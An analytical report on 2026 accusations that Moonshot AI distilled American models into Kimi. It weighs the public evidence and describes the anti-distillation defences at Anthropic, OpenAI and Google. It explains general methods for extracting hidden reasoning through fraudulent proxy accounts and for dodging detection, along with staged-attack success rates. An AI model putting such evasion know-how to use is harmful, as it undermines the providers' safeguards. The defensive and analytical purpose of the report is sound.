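At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, 46 billion tokens would cost $920,000 and 460 billion would cost $9.2 million, even if every token counted as output. Either sum is a tiny fraction of what Moonshot raised in May. Training once on 46 billion tokens would take about 0.3% of the compute used to pretrain K2, since compute rises roughly in line with the number of tokens. Reinforcement learning afterwards would take more compute, because the student model has to write out all of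 its attempts.

A dataset of this size could therefore change how Kimi writes code, uses tools and works through hard problems, but most of its knowledge about the world comes from the trillions of tokens in its pretraining data.

### What Moonshot has disclosed about Kimi's data

Moonshot openly trains Kimi on text written by language models. For K2's pretraining, it had a model rewrite reliable texts in different styles and from different perspectives, so that K2 could learn more from them without training on the same wording repeatedly. In one experiment, an early version of K2 trained ten times on the original text answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly, while a version trained once on each of ten rewrites answered 28.9% correctly. Moonshot used the method on other large collections, but rewrote each of them at most twice. It also turned mathematical documents into something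 like study notes.

Moonshot says that its earlier model K1.5 and other specialised in-house models wrote candidate answers for various post-training tasks, and that people or language models then judged the answers. This is distillation from the company's own models.

The *Kimi K2* report does not identify the model that rewrote the pretraining text or the models that judged answers. It says that K2 first learned to grade from a mix of in-house and open-source preference datasets, which are collections of answers ranked by quality. Public datasets of this kind can include replies from several companies' models, so K2 may have been trained on some outside outputs even if Moonshot never queried those models. The report does not say whether Moonshot distilled a competitor's model.

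At launch, Moonshot said that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, and credited changes in the model's design and improved training and data "recipes", according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot later explained how it had collected the training data but did not release the datasets, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

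## What is the evidence that Moonshot distilled OpenAI and Anthropic models before?

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and US officials repeatedly accused Moonshot of distilling American models without permission. Their best-supported claim is that Moonshot obtained millions of replies from Anthropic's Claude through accounts that hid its identity. It is less certain that Moonshot trained Kimi on those replies, and nobody has shown how much they contributed to Kimi's quality.

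Each of these three claims needs a different kind of proof, though the accusers often treat them as one. A company that sells access to a model can see the requests in its logs and sometimes trace them to a customer, but it can't see what the customer does with the replies. Proving that Moonshot trained on the replies would require training records, a witness from inside Moonshot, or traces in the finished model. Even if Moonshot did train on them, they might have made little difference to the model.

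The main accusations name different teacher models and different versions of Kimi:

| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Teacher models named | Kimi model said to have used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic | Claude | None named |
| 22 July | White House science adviser Michael Kratsios | Claude Fable 5 | K3 |
| 8 September | Three US security agencies | 18 listed, including Fable 5 and GPT-4o | K2 and K3 |
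| September | Anthropic | Mostly Claude Opus | None named |
| 30 September | OpenAI | OpenAI's reasoning models | None reported |
| 28 October | Unnamed people who spoke to The Information | GPT-6 Astra | K3.1 Pro |

Anthropic has the logs but has not said which Kimi model its outputs helped train. None of the accusers who name a Kimi model have published logs.

### Anthropic's first accusation

In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. These requests focused on coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision and agents that operate a computer.

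Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so Moonshot could not simply have opened an account in its own name. Companies in that position typically buy access from proxy services, which spread requests across many accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans.

Anthropic said it traced the campaign to Moonshot through request metadata (information that accompanies a request, such as account or network details), which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is fairly specific evidence, and it would be odd for an impostor to imitate several executives. But Anthropic did not publish the metadata, name the staff or say when the campaign took place, so outsiders cannot check the match.

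Anthropic also has an interest in making the accusation. It competes with Moonshot, and in the same post it argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported.

The volume of exchanges makes it unlikely that Moonshot's engineers were just using Claude for their own programming. Anthropic counted only "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, compared with under 700 across all three companies' campaigns.

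None of this shows what Moonshot did with the replies. Anthropic had better evidence of what MiniMax did, because it detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, and could compare the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. Anthropic reported nothing similar for Moonshot.

The US State Department soon took up the accusation in a cable that told diplomats to raise the distillation of American models with foreign governments and named Moonshot, according to TechRadar. The cable does not appear to have added any evidence. The Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations, saying that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property.

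### The White House and Claude Fable 5

About a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company on X of secretly copying Claude Fable 5 to build it. He also wrote that Moonshot had developed a special platform for distilling US models at scale, according to *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (The News International, 2026). He accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips as well. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported the administration's claim that Moonshot used Fable's outputs to build its model.

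Kratsios's claim went further than Anthropic's in February because he named both the teacher and student models. Anthropic also could not have seen an internal distillation platform directly in its logs. Kratsios may have learned of it from intelligence or someone at the company, or inferred it from the pattern of requests. News accounts of his post mention no supporting evidence.

Several AI researchers publicly objected the next day, calling the accusations "political" and "reckless", according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). They pointed to the lack of evidence, and some cited K3's technical innovations. Their criticism of Kratsios was fair, since he had asked the public to accept a serious charge on trust. But they had not seen Moonshot's training data either, so they could say only that he had not proved his claim.

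OpenAI was more cautious than the White House. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Bloomberg that week that K3 was "pretty good" but that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). An effort to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models was under way when Brockman spoke, though this became known later.

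### Was there time to distil Fable?

In the best-known reply from inside Moonshot, employee Randy Xian wrote on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have set a world record by training a new frontier model in 15 days. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* spelled out the argument that Moonshot would have had to do its research, distillation, training and release within that time.

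The first date is misleading because 1 July was when Fable returned to the market. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reported that on 12 June the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Fable 5 was one of them, so customers had been able to use it before 12 June, which was nearly five weeks before K3's launch.

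Moonshot could not have used Fable continuously for those five weeks. It would have had to collect replies before 12 June or after 1 July, but in the nearly three weeks between, it could have filtered and trained on any replies it already had.

Xian also assumes that Moonshot would have had to build all of K3 after getting access to Fable. But Moonshot could have pretrained K3 well before that and used Fable's outputs in post-training. It might already have had a system for collecting outputs and only needed to point it at Fable. Anthropic reported in February that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

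The dates rule out a strong version of the accusation, that Moonshot designed and pretrained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in response to Fable. Moonshot would also have needed time to test K3 and prepare it for customers, which left less time to make use of Fable's outputs. It could have added them late in K3's post-training, but Fable is unlikely to have been K3's main teacher model.

Xian's reply does not address other Claude models. Moonshot could have trained K3 on months of responses from Claude Opus, in which case the post's points about Fable's release date would be irrelevant.

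### The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory

On 8 September, three US agencies endorsed the Fable claim: the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence abroad. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

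The agencies say Moonshot's campaign began by mid-2025. They say it extracted "significant" Claude Fable 5 data to train K3, and GPT-4o data to train K2. They list 18 models from which it allegedly distilled skills such as software engineering and math. Six are Claude models, seven are OpenAI's, and the rest are from Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The US government was therefore already accusing Moonshot of distilling Google's Gemini models more than two months before Reuters reported that it had begun to do so.

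The advisory gives no number of exchanges for Moonshot and does not explain how the agencies attributed the campaign to the company. The NSA may well have intelligence it can't publish, possibly including information from inside Moonshot that Anthropic and OpenAI don't have. Readers can't judge how good that information is.

The document was prepared with uneven care. Its list for Moonshot includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same Google model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gave away, and GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and which a Chinese developer would have had little reason to copy in 2025.

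The advisory's section on DeepSeek has a more serious problem. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, both after that period and long after the first release of R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later models or updates, but the statement can't be right as written. This is a reason to be careful with the advisory's equally brief statements about which data went into K2 and K3.

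Apart from Fable 5, every model on Moonshot's list dates from 2025 or earlier. The agencies may have had detailed information about Moonshot's activity in 2025 but much less about 2026, when Moonshot presumably did most of K3's post-training.

The claim about GPT-4o and K2 is consistent with the dates, since GPT-4o came out more than a year before K2. But by 2025, GPT-4o's outputs were common in public training datasets and on the web, so K2 could have learned from them even if Moonshot never queried GPT-4o.

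China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day, saying it lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The ministry was right that the agencies had published little evidence about Moonshot, but it had an interest in defending Chinese companies.

### Claude's answers under Kimi's name

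Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also published in September, contains the most detailed account of what Moonshot allegedly did. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to the company between May and July 2026. Its figures for five Chinese companies total about 190 million exchanges, with Alibaba accounting for 151 million and Moonshot for about 12%. The figures cover different periods, so they don't reliably show which company was most active at any one time.

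Moonshot allegedly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 of these requests in one ten-day period, most of them to Opus models. They came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

That is an average of about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day, so an individual account could easily pass for an ordinary user. In the campaign Anthropic described in February, the average was at least 3,400 per account, though over an unknown period. Moonshot, or the proxy service it used, may have learned to send fewer requests from each account.

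According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved at least some of the relayed exchanges and extracted Claude's hidden reasoning to train its own models. Moonshot also fed users' conversations with Kimi into Claude and trained on the responses.

The contents of the requests support the claim that customers didn't know where their data was going. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to China's military, uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military sites. Another was an engineer whose work exposed internal code and live passwords from several major Chinese companies. Neither is likely to have chosen an American company to process this material. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about the relaying.

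Relaying a request isn't distillation in itself, and Moonshot may have had other reasons to do it. Opus might have given customers better answers than Kimi, or Moonshot might have been short of chips to run its own model. Relayed requests were probably also a small part of the 23 million exchanges. If relaying had continued at the ten-day rate from the start of May to the end of July, it would have produced about 2.8 million exchanges, or 12%.

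Anthropic attributes the campaign to Moonshot with "high confidence" but does not explain the technical basis, whereas in February it gave at least a brief explanation. The basis matters because separate companies sometimes use the same proxy services. In the same report, Anthropic says that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To arrive at 23 million, Anthropic would have had to separate Moonshot's traffic from other customers', and any mistakes would affect the count.

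Another complication is that Kimi's weights are open, so any company can host it. In principle, a dishonest host could have sent requests meant for Kimi to Claude instead. Anthropic says that Moonshot itself did this. It may have ruled out another host, but it hasn't published the evidence that outsiders would need to rule one out themselves.

Kratsios and the three agencies had publicly claimed that Moonshot took data from Fable to build K3. The report gives surprisingly little support to this claim, though Anthropic was in the best position to confirm it. In Moonshot's case, Anthropic names only Opus. It says that only one of the cases it describes, a distillation case, involved Fable or its more advanced Mythos models. That case is apparently the one against Z.AI, which tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because of the model's safeguards.

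Several explanations are possible. Anthropic may have left the Fable evidence out of its report, which it says covers only a selection of cases. The government may have had its own sources. Moonshot may have bought Fable's replies from a reseller instead of requesting them itself. Anthropic says that proxy services save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them to AI developers, and that another Chinese company, SenseTime, trained on purchased transcripts. Or the officials may have mistaken Opus for Fable.

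Opus fits K3's schedule much better than Fable does. If Moonshot's 23 million exchanges were spread evenly over the three months, about 19 million took place before K3 launched. Some of those would have come too late to use, but Moonshot would still have had far more time to train on the rest than on anything it got from Fable.

### OpenAI's accusation

OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an organised attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models, starting in the first week of July. OpenAI says the operators did not break its encryption or get into its databases. It calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", which describes what the requests looked like but leaves open what anyone did with the results.

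Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the campaign began at a low level on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. OpenAI says it had fully stopped the campaign by 28 July, when the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

OpenAI said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it was unclear whether all of it was related. The headline of Downing (2026), *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, goes a little further, because "spearheaded" implies that Moonshot's associates led the whole campaign. Nobody has published Moonshot's share of the 16,000 prompts, which could be most of them or a modest fraction.

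OpenAI gave no technical evidence for linking the cluster to Moonshot. When CyberScoop, the security news site that published Johnson's article, asked for more detail, OpenAI declined "for security reasons". That is plausible, because the details would help distillers avoid detection. But OpenAI's attribution has less public support than Anthropic's from February, because Anthropic at least said what kind of match it had found.

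The two companies' accusations support each other to some extent. Both describe large networks of accounts trying to extract hidden reasoning in July, and both trace at least part of the activity to Moonshot. Together, the accusations would be considerably more convincing than either alone if each company had identified Moonshot independently. But one company's identification could have influenced the other's. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, and OpenAI told members of the Frontier Model Forum about its case.

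The campaign OpenAI reported was also far smaller. Even if every two-day period from 1 July to the shutdown on 28 July had been as busy as the peak, there would have been only about 224,000 suspicious prompts, or 1% of the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI counted prompts that fitted a particular pattern, whereas Anthropic counted all the exchanges it linked to Moonshot. A small collection of good reasoning traces can also be more useful for training than a much larger collection of short answers.

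This activity peaked more than a week after K3's launch, so most of it can't have contributed to the model that had impressed Brockman and alarmed the White House. Only the low level of requests in the first half of July came early enough, and Moonshot would have had very little time to use them. Moonshot could still have retrained K3 after launch, because the weights were not yet public when Kratsios made his accusation, since The News International expected their release by 27 July. But Moonshot had already published K3's test results, and it would have been strange to retrain the model in the few days before releasing the weights.

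Anything that Moonshot collected in late July would have been more useful for its next model, K3.1 Pro.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra

On 28 October, five days after Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, The Information reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had both relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. It cited people with direct knowledge of the matter. DeepSeek's model was V4.1-Flash 1017, an upgrade released on 17 October. Reuters summarised the report the next day in an article that Deccan Chronicle published as *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026).

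The Information's sources were talking about training, which the companies' logs don't show. If the sources had direct knowledge, they could connect the requests that OpenAI saw to the model that Moonshot released. Having more than one source also makes a simple misunderstanding less likely.

The sources are still anonymous, and Reuters repeated The Information's reporting without confirming it. "Relied heavily" is also vague. It could mean that Astra wrote a large share of the examples in K3.1 Pro's post-training, that it graded Kimi's attempts during reinforcement learning, or that it supplied a small amount of data that Moonshot considered important.

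Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, which could include training on Astra's outputs. Moonshot has described the reinforcement learning but has not published the full training data, so its account neither confirms nor rules out the claim.

Astra is presumably newer than the OpenAI models the July campaign targeted, since Moonshot was comparing K3 with GPT-5.6 Sol that month. If The Information's sources are right, stopping the July campaign did not cut Moonshot off from OpenAI's outputs for long. Moonshot might have used new accounts, bought transcripts from a reseller, or trained on visible answers without hidden reasoning, but Reuters did not specify the method in its summary.

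The October report suggests that Moonshot was still getting useful material from OpenAI in the autumn. That was only weeks before the November report, in which Reuters' source said that better safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work and that the company had begun using Google and Meta models.

### Did the outputs make Kimi better?

The three US agencies make the strongest public statement about distillation's importance, calling it the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. They cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but this is weak support because the number of replies a company collects doesn't show how much its models learned from them. Moonshot might have collected 23 million exchanges and found that most added little to the data it already had.

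Anthropic made a similar inference in February, when it wrote that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It had evidence that the developers had taken capabilities but published no measurement of how much this contributed to their progress.

Anthropic reported in September that, in its own research, distillation could substantially improve a model's coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected. So the alleged campaigns were large enough to matter. But Anthropic was training its own test models, and one that started out as capable as K3 might have gained less.

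Moonshot instead attributes K3's quality to the model's design and more efficient training. Nathan Lambert's assessment at launch was broadly compatible with that explanation. Some of the researchers who defended Moonshot in July also stressed its technical work.

These are good reasons to doubt that K3 is simply a copy of Claude, but not good evidence that Moonshot didn't use Claude's outputs. A more efficient design helps a model learn from all kinds of data, including another model's replies. K3 could have benefited from both its design and Claude's outputs, and nobody outside Moonshot can say how much each contributed.

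The better architecture that Moonshot cites for K3 would not account for K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3. The two models are the same size, and Moonshot says K3.1 Pro improved through extra post-training. The gain must therefore have come mainly from the examples, tasks and rewards that Moonshot used between July and October, when it allegedly had OpenAI's hidden reasoning and Astra's outputs. Moonshot could have achieved the same gain with its own reinforcement learning.

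## Why would Moonshot turn to Google and Meta?

Reuters' source said Moonshot made the change because safeguards against distillation had slowed its work and because the latest models from Google and Meta were attractive substitutes. The first reason has reasonable support. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences in the autumn of 2026, and both published figures suggesting that distillers now get much less from their models. The second reason is harder to judge because nobody has said which Google and Meta models Moonshot chose. Moonshot had probably used Google's models before, since US agencies had accused it two months earlier of distilling Gemini.

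### How Anthropic protects Claude

The defences Anthropic described on 12 October mainly protect Claude's reasoning traces, which usually teach a student model more than final answers do. Classifier models separate suspicious requests from ordinary ones to catch attempts to extract the traces, and other measures make it harder for a network of accounts to keep probing Claude for them. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts it linked to distillation, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*.

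Anthropic estimates that distillers now harvest around 90% to 99% less data. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes a narrower claim, that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower than before. The two ranges are arithmetically the same, but the second shows that Anthropic was counting hidden reasoning. A distiller with working accounts could still be collecting as many of Claude's final answers as before without affecting this figure.

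A distiller that used to extract a billion reasoning tokens would now get between 10 million and 100 million. A strong model like Kimi might still learn something useful from 100 million tokens of good traces, but 10 million would be little gain for the work of running thousands of accounts.

Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers have become better at passing for ordinary customers, its count would fall even while they kept collecting data. Anthropic calls the evidence "early". The best outside support for its estimate comes from people familiar with Moonshot and Z.AI, who told Reuters that safeguards had slowed both companies.

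杨 reports that Anthropic considers the system roughly as robust as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. Those safeguards have to stop nearly every attempt, because a single detailed answer about a weapon could be dangerous. But a distiller needs a very large number of traces, so Anthropic can let a few through and still spoil the campaign.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

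OpenAI tested its own models with staged attacks. The best-known result in its 20 November post is that one kind of extraction attempt succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures are averages from in-house tests, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

The attempts targeted reasoning from earlier in a conversation. A model working through a long task reasons again at each new request, and OpenAI's system keeps the earlier reasoning for the model to build on. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026) gives a second result, for reasoning about the current request. DoNews generated this report automatically, so the second result needs more caution, although the report's account of the first result matches the others.

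| Developer | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasoning tokens that distillers extract from Claude in real use | 10 to 100 times fewer |
| OpenAI | Success of staged attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests | 54.0% before, 0.2% after |
| OpenAI | Success of staged attempts to extract reasoning about the current request | 22.9% before, 0.9% after |

A distiller needs about two attempts per trace at a success rate of 54%, and 500 at 0.2%. But a sensible distiller would switch to the method that now works best, which is targeting the current request and takes about 111 attempts per trace. Measured by attempts per trace, extraction has therefore become about 60 times harder, which is within the range Anthropic gives for Claude.

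Suppose a distiller wants 100,000 traces and sends 8,000 prompts a day, the average rate that OpenAI saw at the peak of the July campaign. At the old success rate of 54%, it would collect them in a little over three weeks. At the new rate of 0.9%, it would need almost four years, and OpenAI would be banning its accounts the whole time. DoNews puts those bans at thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

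This calculation assumes that real attacks succeed about as often as the staged ones. Real attacks may succeed more often, because distillers can keep adapting after OpenAI has finished testing its defence. An average can also hide one attacking model that succeeds much more often than the rest. DoNews says that OpenAI tested with six attacking models. If the 0.9% gives all six equal weight, one could have succeeded 5.4% of the time while the other five always failed, and distillers would soon switch to that one.

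O'Shei describes two of the measures behind the improvement. One is a classifier that checks what the model sends to outside tools, such as a program that runs code, for leaked hidden reasoning. The other ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it, so if a user edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API discards the reasoning that came after it. OpenAI also trained the models to resist extraction, according to DoNews.

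Each company tested its own defences and chose what to report, and both had reason to want impressive numbers. Neither set of figures shows how much worse a student model becomes when its developer has to work with the data that still gets through. Reinforcement learning can make up for some of the loss, but this takes extra compute, so better defences could slow Moonshot considerably even if they don't limit how good Kimi eventually becomes.

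### What the defences cost

According to 杨, Anthropic's safeguards wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate uses. The share of blocked requests that are legitimate also depends on how common distillation is. Suppose the rate applies to single requests, and that 1,000 out of a million requests are attempts to extract reasoning. A classifier that caught all 1,000 would also block up to 999 legitimate requests, so almost half of the requests it blocked could be legitimate. Most customers would rarely be blocked by mistake, but it could happen every day to a company whose agents send Claude millions of requests.

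Honest developers also lose information. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents, because a strange step in a trace is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. A developer who sees less of the trace may not notice until the agent has deleted something. This is a real drawback for people who care about safety. However, Anthropic and OpenAI already hid most of their models' raw reasoning before the autumn, so the new measures added to an existing problem.

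In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended a more drastic measure, which is to subtly alter the replies sent to suspected distillers so that they are less useful for training. A distiller may not notice the changes and will then waste compute training on the altered replies. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers and might not notice, whereas after a refusal they would at least know that something was wrong.

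The companies also give up sales. Anthropic said it had turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At Claude Opus 5.5's list prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $4 million if all were input and $20 million if all were output. Prices vary by model and large customers often pay less, but the lost revenue is probably tens of millions of dollars. A company less worried about Chinese competitors, or more eager for customers, might decide the defences weren't worth it.

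### What Google and Meta could offer

Google and Meta each have both closed and open-weight models that Moonshot could use as teachers. Google's main models, the Gemini family, are closed, but it also publishes smaller open-weight models called Gemma. Meta has closed models too, and in August 2026 it released an open-weight one, Muse Glimmer. Moonshot would have quite different reasons for choosing each kind.

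By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, ahead of any model from Google or Meta. If Moonshot could have freely chosen one model to train on, it would presumably have picked Anthropic's or OpenAI's. This makes it more likely that access was the reason for the change, as Reuters' source said.

A third-placed model can still be a very good one to train on. Models fail on different problems, and a developer that filters the replies keeps mainly the successful ones, so Moonshot could learn from Gemini wherever Gemini succeeds and Kimi doesn't. It would have a reason to do this even if Claude were still easy to copy. The three US agencies say that Chinese developers try to take the best capabilities of each leading American model, which suggests that they never wanted to learn from just one.

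Price is unlikely to have mattered much, because even Claude's outputs would have cost Moonshot a tiny fraction of the money it raised in May.

Gemini's reasoning isn't obviously more visible than Claude's either, since Google now hides the full traces too. Moonshot would therefore have had to find Gemini's traces easier to extract, or decide that final answers and summaries were good enough.

Open-weight models solve the access problem, because their reasoning isn't hidden and the developer has no accounts to ban. But if Moonshot used Gemma and Muse Glimmer, it would have been training Kimi on the outputs of models that were, on the whole, worse than Kimi. Even Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro in Raschka's comparison.

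Moonshot might still have a use for Google's and Meta's models. A weaker model can be better at a particular skill, or good enough for routine jobs such as sorting and rewriting text. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled includes OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, which is far weaker than Kimi K3. If the list is right, Moonshot has found a use for a weaker model before.

The shortage of chips is another reason to prefer closed models. Gemini's replies are generated on Google's chips, while running a downloaded model takes compute that Moonshot could have used to train Kimi. That alone makes buying replies attractive to a company that rents its compute and may be about to lose some of it.

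Closed models are therefore the likelier substitutes, especially since Reuters' source spoke of the companies' latest releases. That would make the defences around those models important and the terms of use a more serious problem for Moonshot.

### Google's own defences

Distillers were interested in Gemini well before Anthropic and OpenAI improved their defences. In February 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning traces. Google said its systems detected the campaign as it happened and protected the traces.

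The campaign was small compared with the ones Anthropic has reported. Its 100,000 prompts equal less than 0.5% of the 23 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot. But the prompts were meant specifically to extract reasoning traces, and 100,000 full traces would have been a valuable dataset if the campaign had worked.

Google did not say who was responsible for the February campaign, so it can't be linked to Moonshot. It shows only that somebody was already trying to extract Gemini's reasoning on a fairly large scale. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, noted in June that Anthropic and OpenAI had named Chinese companies, while Google had documented similar activity without saying who was behind it.

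Google has since added other protections, including a way to recognise models that have learned from Gemini, according to 自由時報 (the Liberty Times). This could help Google find out afterwards who had trained on Gemini's replies, but it doesn't stop anyone collecting them, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's measures are meant to.

Google's February account gives no success rate for extraction attempts and no estimate of how much data distillers get, so it doesn't show whether Gemini is easier to copy than Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra. The Information's report that Gemini had become the most sought-after target in China suggests that distillers think Gemini is easier to copy, or at least easy enough.

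Meta has fewer options for Muse Glimmer. It can set licence terms and look for signs of the model's outputs in other companies' models, but it has no requests to inspect. The kinds of defence Anthropic and OpenAI describe would work only for Meta's closed models.

### What the companies share

Google should have had some warning of distillers' methods. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation. It cited people familiar with the matter and called this a rare collaboration between direct rivals.

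Sharing information between providers helps because, according to the US agencies, Chinese companies deliberately divide their distillation operations between several providers and platforms so that no single one sees the whole campaign. A few hundred requests from one network might look ordinary to Google, but not if it knows that Anthropic has just banned the same network for extracting Claude's reasoning.

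Sharing information helps much less with the defences that seem to have made the biggest difference this autumn. Knowing which accounts to watch doesn't make Gemini's hidden reasoning any harder to extract. For that, Google would have to train the model to resist extraction, build classifiers suited to it and accept that some legitimate requests would be blocked. The companies had been sharing information for more than seven months when Reuters published its story, and distillers apparently still found Gemini worth targeting.

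The arrangement may also have had gaps. Bloomberg named only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as participants, although Meta has belonged to the Forum since 2024. If Meta was not taking part, a distiller could more easily have gone unrecognised there. The agencies wanted the sharing to include cloud platforms and services that resell access to many companies' models, because some of these services remove details that identify the customer.

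### Do defences only move distillers elsewhere?

Anthropic argued in October that if only some developers defend their models, distillers will move to the others. Wes (2026), in *[GAME THEORY] The Model Was Not Breached. It Was Mined*, had similarly argued on a security company's blog in September that when one provider tightens its controls, the traffic can move to a reseller, a cloud service or a rival's model. The Reuters story looks like a clear example of this. Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to copy, and within weeks a source said that Moonshot had begun using Google's and Meta's.

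Moonshot could have moved from Claude to OpenAI's models, and then to Google's and Meta's, as each became harder to use. The timing fits fairly well. Anthropic reported on 12 October that its new methods were already working. In OpenAI's tests, it was still easy to extract reasoning from GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. The Information's sources say that Moonshot relied heavily on that model for K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October. By 20 November, OpenAI had closed most of that gap in GPT-6.2 Astra. The report about Google and Meta came six days later.

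However, that sequence may partly reflect when each company investigated rather than when Moonshot used its models. Anthropic can see only the requests sent to Claude, and OpenAI only those sent to its own models. Even if Moonshot had been using four companies' models all year, each company would have reported only its own part.

The agencies' September list for Moonshot already included models from the Gemini 2.5 generation, which is some evidence that this happened. The agencies also list Gemini models for DeepSeek and MiniMax. If the agencies are right, Moonshot was distilling Gemini long before the autumn crackdown, and "has begun" is wrong about Google, unless the source meant the newest Gemini models or a much larger effort. The advisory has errors elsewhere, so it isn't conclusive.

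The agencies' summary of the campaigns mentions variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Neither the summary nor their list for Moonshot includes a Meta model, so a move to Meta would be better evidence of displacement than a move to Google. But the Meta half of the claim is the one that rests on Reuters' single source.

Distillers also switch teacher models without being forced to. Anthropic saw MiniMax turn to a newer Claude model within a day of its release. Reuters' source mentioned the appeal of Google's and Meta's latest releases as well as the safeguards, so Moonshot might have wanted those models anyway. But their appeal probably isn't the whole explanation, since Anthropic and OpenAI still had the two highest-ranked models.

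Even if the defences did push Moonshot towards Google and Meta, they may also have slowed it down. Accounts of slower work at Moonshot and Z.AI suggest that defences do more than move distillers to new teachers. Finding a new teacher takes time, and the replacement may be worse or may reveal less of its reasoning.

Suppose a distiller collects 100 million reasoning tokens a week: 50 million from Claude, 30 million from OpenAI's models and 20 million from Gemini. If Anthropic and OpenAI each reduce what it can collect from them by 90%, it is left with 28 million. To get back to 100 million, it would have to take 92 million from Gemini, 4.6 times as much as before. Google would have a good chance of noticing that increase, and could check its logs to see whether distillers had shifted to Gemini. It has not published any such figures.

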